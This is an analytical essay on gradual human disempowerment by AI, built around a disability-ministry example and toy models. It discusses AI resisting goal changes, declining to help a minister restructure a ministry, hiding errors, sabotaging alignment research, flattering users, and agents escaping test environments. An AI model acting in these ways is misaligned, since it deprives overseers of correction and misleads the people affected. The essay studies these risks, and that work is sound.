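Kulveit thinks the head of a large state or company is often more its servant than its principal, and expects government AI to serve the institution rather than the person at its head.

Suppose a ministry uses AI to decide claims for a disability benefit. The AI finds that a badly worded form has led it to refuse 40,000 people who qualified. Paying them £5,000 each would cost £200 million, and there is an election next month. A perfectly aligned AI's next step depends on who its principal is.

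| Principal | What the AI does | Who can change its course |
|---|---|---|
| The minister | Tells only the minister, and keeps the error quiet until after the election if asked | The minister |
| The ministry | Corrects the form but leaves old cases closed, to protect the budget and the ministry's reputation | Nobody in particular |
| The law | Pays all 40,000, whatever the minister prefers | Parliament and the courts |
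| The citizens | Publishes the error and does what it thinks most citizens want | Citizens, if they can check what it thinks they want |

An AI that serves the minister concentrates power, because it won't tell a newspaper about the 40,000 people, as human officials might have. Kulveit points out that aligning American government AI with the president would move the country from a republic towards a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to resist. If they succeeded, the AI would probably be aligned with the institution instead.

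Kulveit worries about the case where the AI serves the ministry. The minister might never hear about the error, and every official might privately want to pay. The AI would follow the ministry's targets, budget and past decisions, which together favour leaving the cases closed. If a new minister asked how to break up the ministry, the AI might decline to help.

Davidson asks why the people in office wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. A disability ministry exists to pay disabled people, so an AI that took this purpose seriously would reopen the cases. But an AI that learned the ministry's goals from ten years of promotions and reprimands might conclude that the goal is to stay within budget. I find Kulveit's scenario quite plausible for one ministry but less plausible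 for a whole state, because a parliament that found out could rewrite the AI's instructions, and its members would have selfish reasons to do so.

An AI that serves the law looks safer, but it would do nothing for people the statute unfairly leaves out. Serving the citizens is hard because they disagree, and some would rather keep the £200 million. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud says that if government payments were people's only income, many might feel forced to become full-time activists, since the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their group more. Loyal AI representatives could intensify this competition.

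Civil servants in many countries already have a mixture of principals, because they obey the minister only within the law. An AI could also rank the law above the minister, and it would then pay the 40,000 if the statute required it. Whoever could change that ranking would have a great deal of power, so it would be unwise to give the minister or the company that supplied the AI the ability to change it.

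### Bargains that aligned AI would help people make

People might also give up control knowingly. In one imagined case, a ruler takes a century of power and lets an AI system take over afterwards. Davidson objected that this story seems to involve misalignment, because otherwise the ruler could hand over to an AI that represented the ruler's interests. The story's author disagreed, answering that circumstances can force people to choose between power now and control later, and that those who choose control later may lose to rivals before they can enjoy it.

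Krueger describes a smaller bargain of this kind. An AI system tells its user that it can build a successor that will make the user win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The user accepts. The AI has been honest and has done what the user asked. If users accepted seven such offers in a row, and the risks were independent, the chance that all seven successors were aligned would be about 48% (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48).

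To show why people might accept losing control to AI, Krueger imagines two teams, A and B, each made up of people and their AI. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive, but that its people will no longer be in power.

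A critic replied in the same discussion that team B's condition should put it at almost no disadvantage if alignment is solved. Its AI could compete exactly as team A's does, making every decision along the way, and still let people decide how to use what it gained. Keeping those people alive would take a tiny fraction of a very powerful AI's resources.

The critic also worked out a case in which alignment isn't solved. Suppose AI companies A and B are in a race that only one can win, and B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. B spends an extra month on alignment, which has a 50% chance of working. B then has a one-in-three chance of winning, because it must have been more than a month ahead. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is therefore one in six (1/3 × 1/2), compared with one in two if it needed no delay. Misalignment causes this large drop,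 so the example fits Davidson's thesis.

B's prospects depend largely on whether it must accept this delay once or repeatedly. The critic expects that one delay might be enough, because aligned AI could then help to align its successors. Krueger expects the delays to continue even if the AI is in fact aligned, because trusting a system without strong evidence is irresponsible and such evidence is expensive. Companies that decide a system "seems aligned" and release it would keep winning. B's chance of surviving two races on the terms above would be one in 36.

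A and B could agree that both will take the extra month. Davidson expects truthful AI advisers to make such agreements easier, but two replies to his notes give reasons to doubt this. One is that there is often no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperating, so the parties may fail to agree even if they all want a deal. The other is that political leaders already have access to good advisers but regularly appoint bad ones.

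### AI that accepts correction

Some critics think corrigible AI would solve the problem. A corrigible system lets people change its goals or shut it down through designated channels. On this view, using one extends what a person can do, as an artificial leg does, while using an independent agent is more like being carried.

Such a system is hard to build because an AI that has partly learned a goal often has a reason to resist further changes to that goal. For example, a cleaning robot that cares only about tidy floors would expect untidier floors if its owner also taught it to care about the cat. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without worsening the AI's performance. The method uses the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could block an update without penalty.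 If the AI gets the same reward for accepting the update, it has nothing to gain by resisting.

A method like this could remove one obstacle to correction, but it doesn't determine who controls the designated channel. In the ministry, that could be the minister, a committee or the supplier. It also doesn't give people a reason to use the channel when correction would put them at a disadvantage. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, argues that people could lose power permanently even if they could shut AI systems down. Kulveit, Krueger and two others who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* mentored that project, so it isn't independent support for their view.

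Duvenaud makes a related argument with a story about monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have completely loyal human representatives, while other humans care only about their own growth and security. The loyal representatives can see what is happening, but they can't create wealth as freely as independent humans, so they gradually become a small and weak constituency. Companies bid for the forest and the government taxes it. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent.

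Every representative in the story is aligned with its monkey, but the story also depends on humans who serve no monkey. Their counterparts would be AI systems that serve no person. Davidson could fairly call those systems misaligned, while Kulveit could reply that they might be aligned with companies and governments. Duvenaud says the analogy is complicated and he isn't certain of his conclusion. He sees the main open question as whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together.

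### AI that serves people imperfectly

An AI might be aligned enough not to seek power, but not enough to serve people well. It might do good work only where somebody checks, or subtly flatter its users. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a threat in this intermediate case, and compares it to the slow failure Christiano described, perhaps with somewhat better alignment.

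But Davidson doubts that this intermediate state would last. Companies could set millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. The systems would have years to work while people gradually lost influence. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, they would help produce better-aligned successors, which would make faster progress. If they made none, they might be sabotaging the work, which is the older worry about power-seeking AI, or producing useless research that scored well, without trying to hide it. Davidson thinks people would probably notice the useless research and try to fix the problem, though he grants that it might persist.

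Whether the intermediate state lasts depends on how quickly new faults appear. Suppose AI systems act against people's interests in 10% of important decisions, and each year of research removes half of the faults. If no new faults appear, the rate falls below 0.1% in seven years. But if more capable systems bring new faults that raise the rate by one percentage point each year, it settles at 2%.

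Davidson then makes the strongest case he can against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms selling products based on their models. In this scenario, the most competitive AI systems don't seek power, but they use part of what they produce for pointless ends of their own.

A person could be better off using a less aligned AI. Suppose a well-aligned system earns its owner £100, while a less aligned rival earns £300, spends £180 on its own ends and leaves the owner £120. Every owner has a reason to switch, and if they all do, people's share of the income falls from 100% to 40%. In Davidson's extreme version, the systems keep more than 99%.

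Millions of AI researchers could still work on the problem, but fewer and fewer people would ask them to. Customers would come to prefer AI that played the losses down, and developers would stop studying losses that made them look bad. Leaders would have only weak selfish reasons to stop the process, because they wouldn't expect to die. They would also struggle to enforce a treaty, because one country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of the other country's AI to check that it would keep its promises. Neither country would allow this, for fear of leaking secrets.

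Davidson concludes that this threat is coherent but unlikely, because it requires very large cultural changes and he expects power to be concentrated enough to make coordination easier. His argument about instability assumes that people want to correct the faults, but this scenario includes a fairly detailed account of why they might stop wanting to. I find the threat more worrying than Davidson does because of the arithmetic of the £120 owner, although that arithmetic depends on misaligned systems remaining far more productive than aligned ones.

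Davidson also tries a version in which researchers have solved alignment. Companies could build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and truthful answers embarrass the companies. Eventually even the companies' owners believe their products are truthful, and nobody gets a warning. Davidson found this more convincing than he expected. His main doubts are that AI will have to be truthful about anything people can check, and this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects, and that employees will want truthful models for their own use. The AI is aligned with a company that wants a popular product, but not with the users who need the warning, so the scenario arguably doesn't show that people could lose control to AI aligned with them.

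One reply to Davidson adds that misalignment becomes more dangerous when nobody needs people's work, because that need has restrained even terrible governments. If so, misalignment that causes only nuisances today could become catastrophic later without getting any worse.

### Whether handing over decisions would be bad

Davidson criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for seeming to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving important decisions to them to letting a ten-year-old decide. He thinks aligned AI could make better decisions and increase people's "effective control of the situation", so refusing to hand decisions over could be a grave mistake.

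This makes sense if control means setting and achieving goals. Chin and colleagues likewise don't require people to control AI systems directly, as long as they keep control of the things they care about. For example, some insulin pumps adjust the dose every five minutes. A diabetic who uses one makes far fewer dosing decisions than before but has better control of their blood sugar. They can also take the pump off, so they are delegating these decisions.

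Now suppose that the manufacturer chooses the target blood sugar and nobody can change the setting or remove the pump. The patient may be healthier than ever if the manufacturer's doctors choose well, and might even have agreed to the arrangement, but control over the treatment has passed to the manufacturer. Davidson's argument that AI would make better decisions supports both pumps equally, so it can't by itself show that people should give up the power to correct AI.

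Chin and colleagues report that Nyholm (2022) challenged the assumption that having control over AI is always good and losing it always bad. Self-control is usually good, but control over others can be terrible, as slavery shows, so some forms of control over AI may be wrong too. They also report Vacek's (2023) reply that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

Nyholm's argument matters most if AI systems have interests, but the same distinction applies to people's control over one another. A minister who can order an AI to hide that 40,000 claims were wrongly refused has more control than one whose AI obeys the law, but that extra control leaves the claimants worse off.

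If AI decides well, people who only delegate to it can get most of the benefit and still stop it when it goes wrong. A case for a permanent handoff therefore needs a further advantage that exists only if people can't take the decisions back. As one possible example, Davidson mentions that rival countries might be able to make a fully credible peace agreement only by giving AI systems full military power, since neither could then break its promise. This might prevent a war, but a mistake in the systems' goals would be very hard to correct, so the countries would need extremely good evidence that the systems were aligned.

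### Aligned models and the institutions that use them

Current models don't provide such evidence, since AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Claude's tendency to agree too readily with users' suspicions is a milder fault and a fairly good example of intermediate alignment, because it can mislead people without trying to gain power. Customers who find out that a model works against them have a reason to avoid it, but they have less reason to avoid one whose misbehaviour benefits them at someone else's expense.

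Even a model that passed every honesty test could work for an institution that doesn't serve people. Suppose the disability ministry chose a model that had never cheated in 10,000 test runs. The model might carry out its instructions honestly under any of the four principals. If it were instructed to protect the budget, the 40,000 cases would stay closed and the model could still have a perfect score. To find out whether the ministry was serving its claimants, an auditor would have to examine who wrote the instructions, whether the AI reported errors that the ministry would rather not know about, and how many wrongly refused claimants were eventually paid.

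## Whether people could take delegated control back

Suppose an auditor finds that the disability ministry's AI has been protecting the budget, and the minister wants people to decide claims again, as she has every right to order. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the loss of control need not be permanent as long as people have effective decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. These could become hard to use if competitors keep delegating, if unused skills and systems decay, or if a loss of influence in one institution weakens people in others.

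### Competitors who keep delegating

Unlike the ministry, the delivery company has competitors. Suppose it takes in £10.4 million a year and spends £10 million when AI agents make most of its decisions. If the owner hires people to review those decisions for £600,000, a profit of £400,000 becomes a loss of £200,000. The owner can pass on the cost only if customers will pay extra for human review or rivals have to pay for it too. If the review cost £100,000, the company would still make a profit. Competition therefore prevents a company from taking back control only when doing so costs more than the company can afford to lose.

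*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects taking control back from AI to become more disruptive over time. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI just to keep up, and people who try to oversee it mostly find that commerce now moves too fast for them to follow. Armed forces would be worse off, because a country that removed AI from its military might be unable to defend itself.

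A law that made every delivery company pay for human review would remove the disadvantage at home. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries that adopt such rules might also fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in states where people have the least influence. This concern is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on how much the rules cost. Many countries have kept minimum wages and safety laws for decades despite competition from countries with weaker ones.

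### Skills and systems that fall out of use

Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI to dependence on the power grid, which nobody could shut down without immense harm. They also argue, without measuring it, that people would lose the skills they needed to take over again. The experiment on students who coded with an agent lasted only one sitting, so it can't show how fast experienced workers forget how to do a job.

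Suppose the ministry had 600 caseworkers when the AI took over, and that 15% of those who can still do the job retire or lose the skill each year. After ten years, about 118 are left. If each of them can train four others in two years, the ministry will have about 590 caseworkers two years after the minister's order. After 20 years, only about 23 are left, and training at the same rate takes four years to bring the number to 575. Losing skills on this scale slows reversal but doesn't make it impossible. The AI can keep deciding claims in the meantime, if the minister trusts it for that long.

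The ministry could also keep 30 people in practice by giving them a twentieth of the claims. It could then rebuild the whole workforce within four years, however long ago the AI took over. A company in a price war would be tempted to cut such jobs first, so competition can make the loss of skills worse.

Decay in the systems around the work may be harder to repair. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems drafting laws and regulations that suit machines better than human readers. If the benefit rules had grown to 90,000 pages that only an AI could apply consistently, former caseworkers would be little help. Parliament would have to simplify the rules before people could be trained to use them.

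### How losses could spread between institutions

The minister would need money from parliament and probably some public support, so healthier institutions would have to help repair the ministry. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that institutions would correct one another in this way:

- Influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway both governments and public attitudes.
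- Using one institution to correct another can move the problem. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect people, it gains power over how citizens understand the world, including the state itself. If citizens instead get more direct power over the state, harmful changes in culture can affect the state more easily.
- The same incentives operate everywhere. AI companies oppose some regulation to protect future profits, states compete in AI research, and some people try to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with AI.

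The first reason could also support the opposite conclusion, because the links between the economy, culture and the state can carry harm or good and don't favour either. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks why the three wouldn't help keep one another good, given that they start good. He had read the paper as saying that people first lose economic power, then their influence over culture and the state. If people kept their economic power, the same links should help them keep that influence.

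A co-author of the paper replies that the economy and culture can go wrong together even when they are tightly linked. Davidson agrees that human power isn't guaranteed to last, and that competition could make culture favour handing power to AI even if people hadn't lost economic power first. But he would describe this as competitive pressure to rely on misaligned AI, rather than as three institutions making one another worse.

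### A toy model of both outcomes

A simple model shows how the same links could protect people's influence or destroy it. Let x be people's influence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and suppose it is equal in two linked institutions, such as the economy and the state. In each period, it changes in both by

r(x − 0.5) − p

Here r is the strength of the link, and p is displacement pressure, the influence people lose each period because AI replaces them. While people have more than half of the influence in one institution, they can use it to strengthen their position in the other. Once they have less than half, the link weakens that position.

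If x starts at 0.9 and r is 0.1, the link adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 in the first period. People's influence therefore holds if p is below 0.04. If p is above 0.04, influence falls, and it falls faster each period because the link adds less.

| Period | Influence if p = 0.03 | Influence if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
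| 25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured r or p, and the point at which links start to work against people needn't be one half. But in this model, Davidson could accept the paper's entire account of how institutions affect one another and still expect the opposite outcome, because Davidson disagrees with it about the size of the pressure.

Davidson also argues that people can leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problems appear, because a slow process gives them time to understand it and get help from powerful AI. With a coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, it may be too late by the time anyone sees the danger.

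Suppose people in the right-hand column respond by cutting p from 0.05 to 0.03. If they do this in period 5, their influence recovers. In period 10, the same cut is too small, because p would have to fall below about 0.024. From period 17, their influence is below one half, and even removing the pressure completely wouldn't stop the fall. But in period 5, people still have 0.84 of the influence and may not feel that much is wrong. Davidson's advice is therefore much safer if people can measure their influence well enough to notice a small decline.

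### Jedlička's critique

This model does not include strikes, riots or voters removing a government. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection to the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh. He argues that feedback in these scenarios only ever increases the danger, and that people in them watch the slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past technological upheavals have repeatedly led to organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

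People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. A forecast can also prove false because people act on it. For example, people who expect AI to disempower them may organise to prevent it. Jedlička calls the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development a "social singularity". It could come before the technological singularity, the anticipated threshold in AI development, and might even prevent it.

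Jedlička sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and a 2023 strike by American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI. The workers threatened by AI are now often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and workers' rights, while China's ruling party keeps tight control over companies, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

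The model can include opposition by adding a term m(0.9 − x), where m is the strength of the opposition, so that people win back some influence each period in proportion to what they have lost. With p at 0.05 and m at 0.15, people's influence falls towards 0.7 and stays there. With m at 0.05, their influence still reaches zero, but in period 35 instead of period 25. Jedlička's objection therefore makes a smooth decline less likely, but opposition has to be strong to prevent one.

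Past revolts against machines are good evidence that people resist, but not that they succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made breaking the machines punishable by death.

### What defenders can answer

Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss protest but expect a state with advanced AI to stop it early. In the model, m would then shrink as people lost influence, and opposition would be weakest when they needed it most. The screenwriters could strike because studios needed their scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would have to rely on public sympathy.

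Jedlička concedes much of this. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the record of societies correcting themselves may reflect survivorship bias, since we hear less from those that didn't. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that protects it, so people could mobilise for AI as well as against it. But the defenders' answer applies mainly to a late stage. Police forces and armies still consist largely of people, so opposition that starts early faces a much weaker state than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

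Opposition from below might not be necessary if the people at the top wanted to stop. Davidson thinks there are few enough of them to agree, and that because they deal with one another repeatedly, anyone who breaks an agreement can expect to be punished later.

They would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, a problem that one of the paper's authors raised in reply. Fear of punishment can help countries keep an agreement, but it doesn't help them choose one. Suppose two countries would each get 20 from continuing to race, and 100 between them from an agreement to keep people in charge. The country with the better AI demands 70 because it is ahead. The other demands 50 because it has just as many people. The demands add up to 120, so they reach no deal, even though any split that gave each more than 20 would leave both better off.

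In his own attempt to make the best case for the paper, Davidson adds other obstacles. The elite might include hundreds of officials, company owners and senior staff at AI companies, and checks and balances within democracies would make it harder for any of them to commit their country. Some might refuse a deal that benefits both sides because they think the other side has done terrible things. He cites the wars between Israel and the Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine as examples of this kind of deadlock.

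This is probably defenders' strongest answer, since it doesn't require leaders to be ignorant or AI to seek power, but it is incomplete. Countries eventually settle many disputes over how to divide gains, and they agreed to protect the ozone layer despite unequal costs. A bargaining failure causes a permanent loss only if the delay lasts until people can no longer reverse the process. Critch's story of automated companies that trade only with one another has the same gap, because it doesn't explain why governments don't act in time.

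### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026). The government lifted the controls after the company agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

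For 19 days, the government, rather than Anthropic or its customers, could decide whether anyone used these models. Citizens gained much less control. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. The government apparently acted on Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, not on a formal test or agreed threshold. It has since created an unpublished framework for advanced models, and according to Conner, it is unclear even which models the framework covers. Officials still see export controls as a way to influence AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, defended them in October by arguing that models must not have control over humans.

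The case is good evidence that a government can stop a model that one company operates for its customers, but weak evidence that a society could stop relying on AI, because customers could switch to a competitor's model. The Foreign Policy In Focus article argues that the government found the ban hard to sustain because other companies offered similar capabilities. That would be the competition problem on a small scale. But the government may also have ended the ban because the new safeguards gave it what it wanted. If the government had withdrawn every comparable model at once, many customers, with no substitute, would have had to give the work back to people or leave it undone.

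### Chinese models in American companies

A government can't withdraw a model in this way once companies have downloaded it. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Many of the best models with public weights are Chinese. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use these Chinese models.

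Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised the report as warning that removing these models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's foreword uses those terms for American networks' earlier reliance on equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about this equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen fear that AI will follow the same pattern, but say that replacing models "can take months of work". They expect the models to be harder to find, because companies can modify them, rename them and build them into other products.

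Evidence from companies also suggests a timescale of months. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, and said it could switch away from most of the others. These are the company's own estimates, and it has a reason to play down its dependence when answering Congress.

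DoorDash can therefore still change course, but less quickly than before. In one respect, it has more control than Anthropic's customers had in June, because nobody can remotely switch off a model that it has downloaded. The American government has less control over these models than it had over Anthropic, because it can't recall them with one letter and may not know who has them. Airbnb and DoorDash pay the Chinese developers nothing, so even spending figures are little help in estimating how many companies use such models.

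DoorDash's six months is also the time needed to replace one AI model with another, which leaves the work with AI. Airbnb uses a Chinese model to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. At five minutes per summary, people working eight-hour days could replace it only if there were about 2,600 of them. Airbnb would probably do without most of the summaries instead. If a law made thousands of companies switch models at once, they would compete for the same engineers and the same few substitutes. The two chairmen, who want Congress to support American alternatives, say no American open model yet offers the same combination of price, performance and flexibility.

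### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and commentators disagree about how much AI contributed. GZERO Media's *Three takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result to living costs, the war in Iran and deportations. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits Democrats' use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

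Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres, the clearest case of citizens taking back a decision. Hashim also cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned US data-centre capacity. The votes are the kind of opposing feedback that Jedlička says gradual scenarios leave out, and they came through ordinary elections instead of riots.

Voters in these places gained power over what companies may build near them, which is different from power over what AI decides. Some may have cared more about electricity bills or noise than about human control, but a ban slows the growth of AI whatever its supporters' motives. In the toy model, the measures reduce p but don't directly raise x. They don't affect existing data centres, and companies can build elsewhere. If a country had 100 units of capacity and planned to add 50, stopping 45% of the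 expansion would still leave it with 127.5 units.

National laws could reach further, for example by requiring human review of certain decisions nationwide, so that no domestic company would gain by refusing it. Hashim considers strong AI legislation much more likely after the election. But Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes, and that analysts expect companies' spending on AI to remain robust in 2027.
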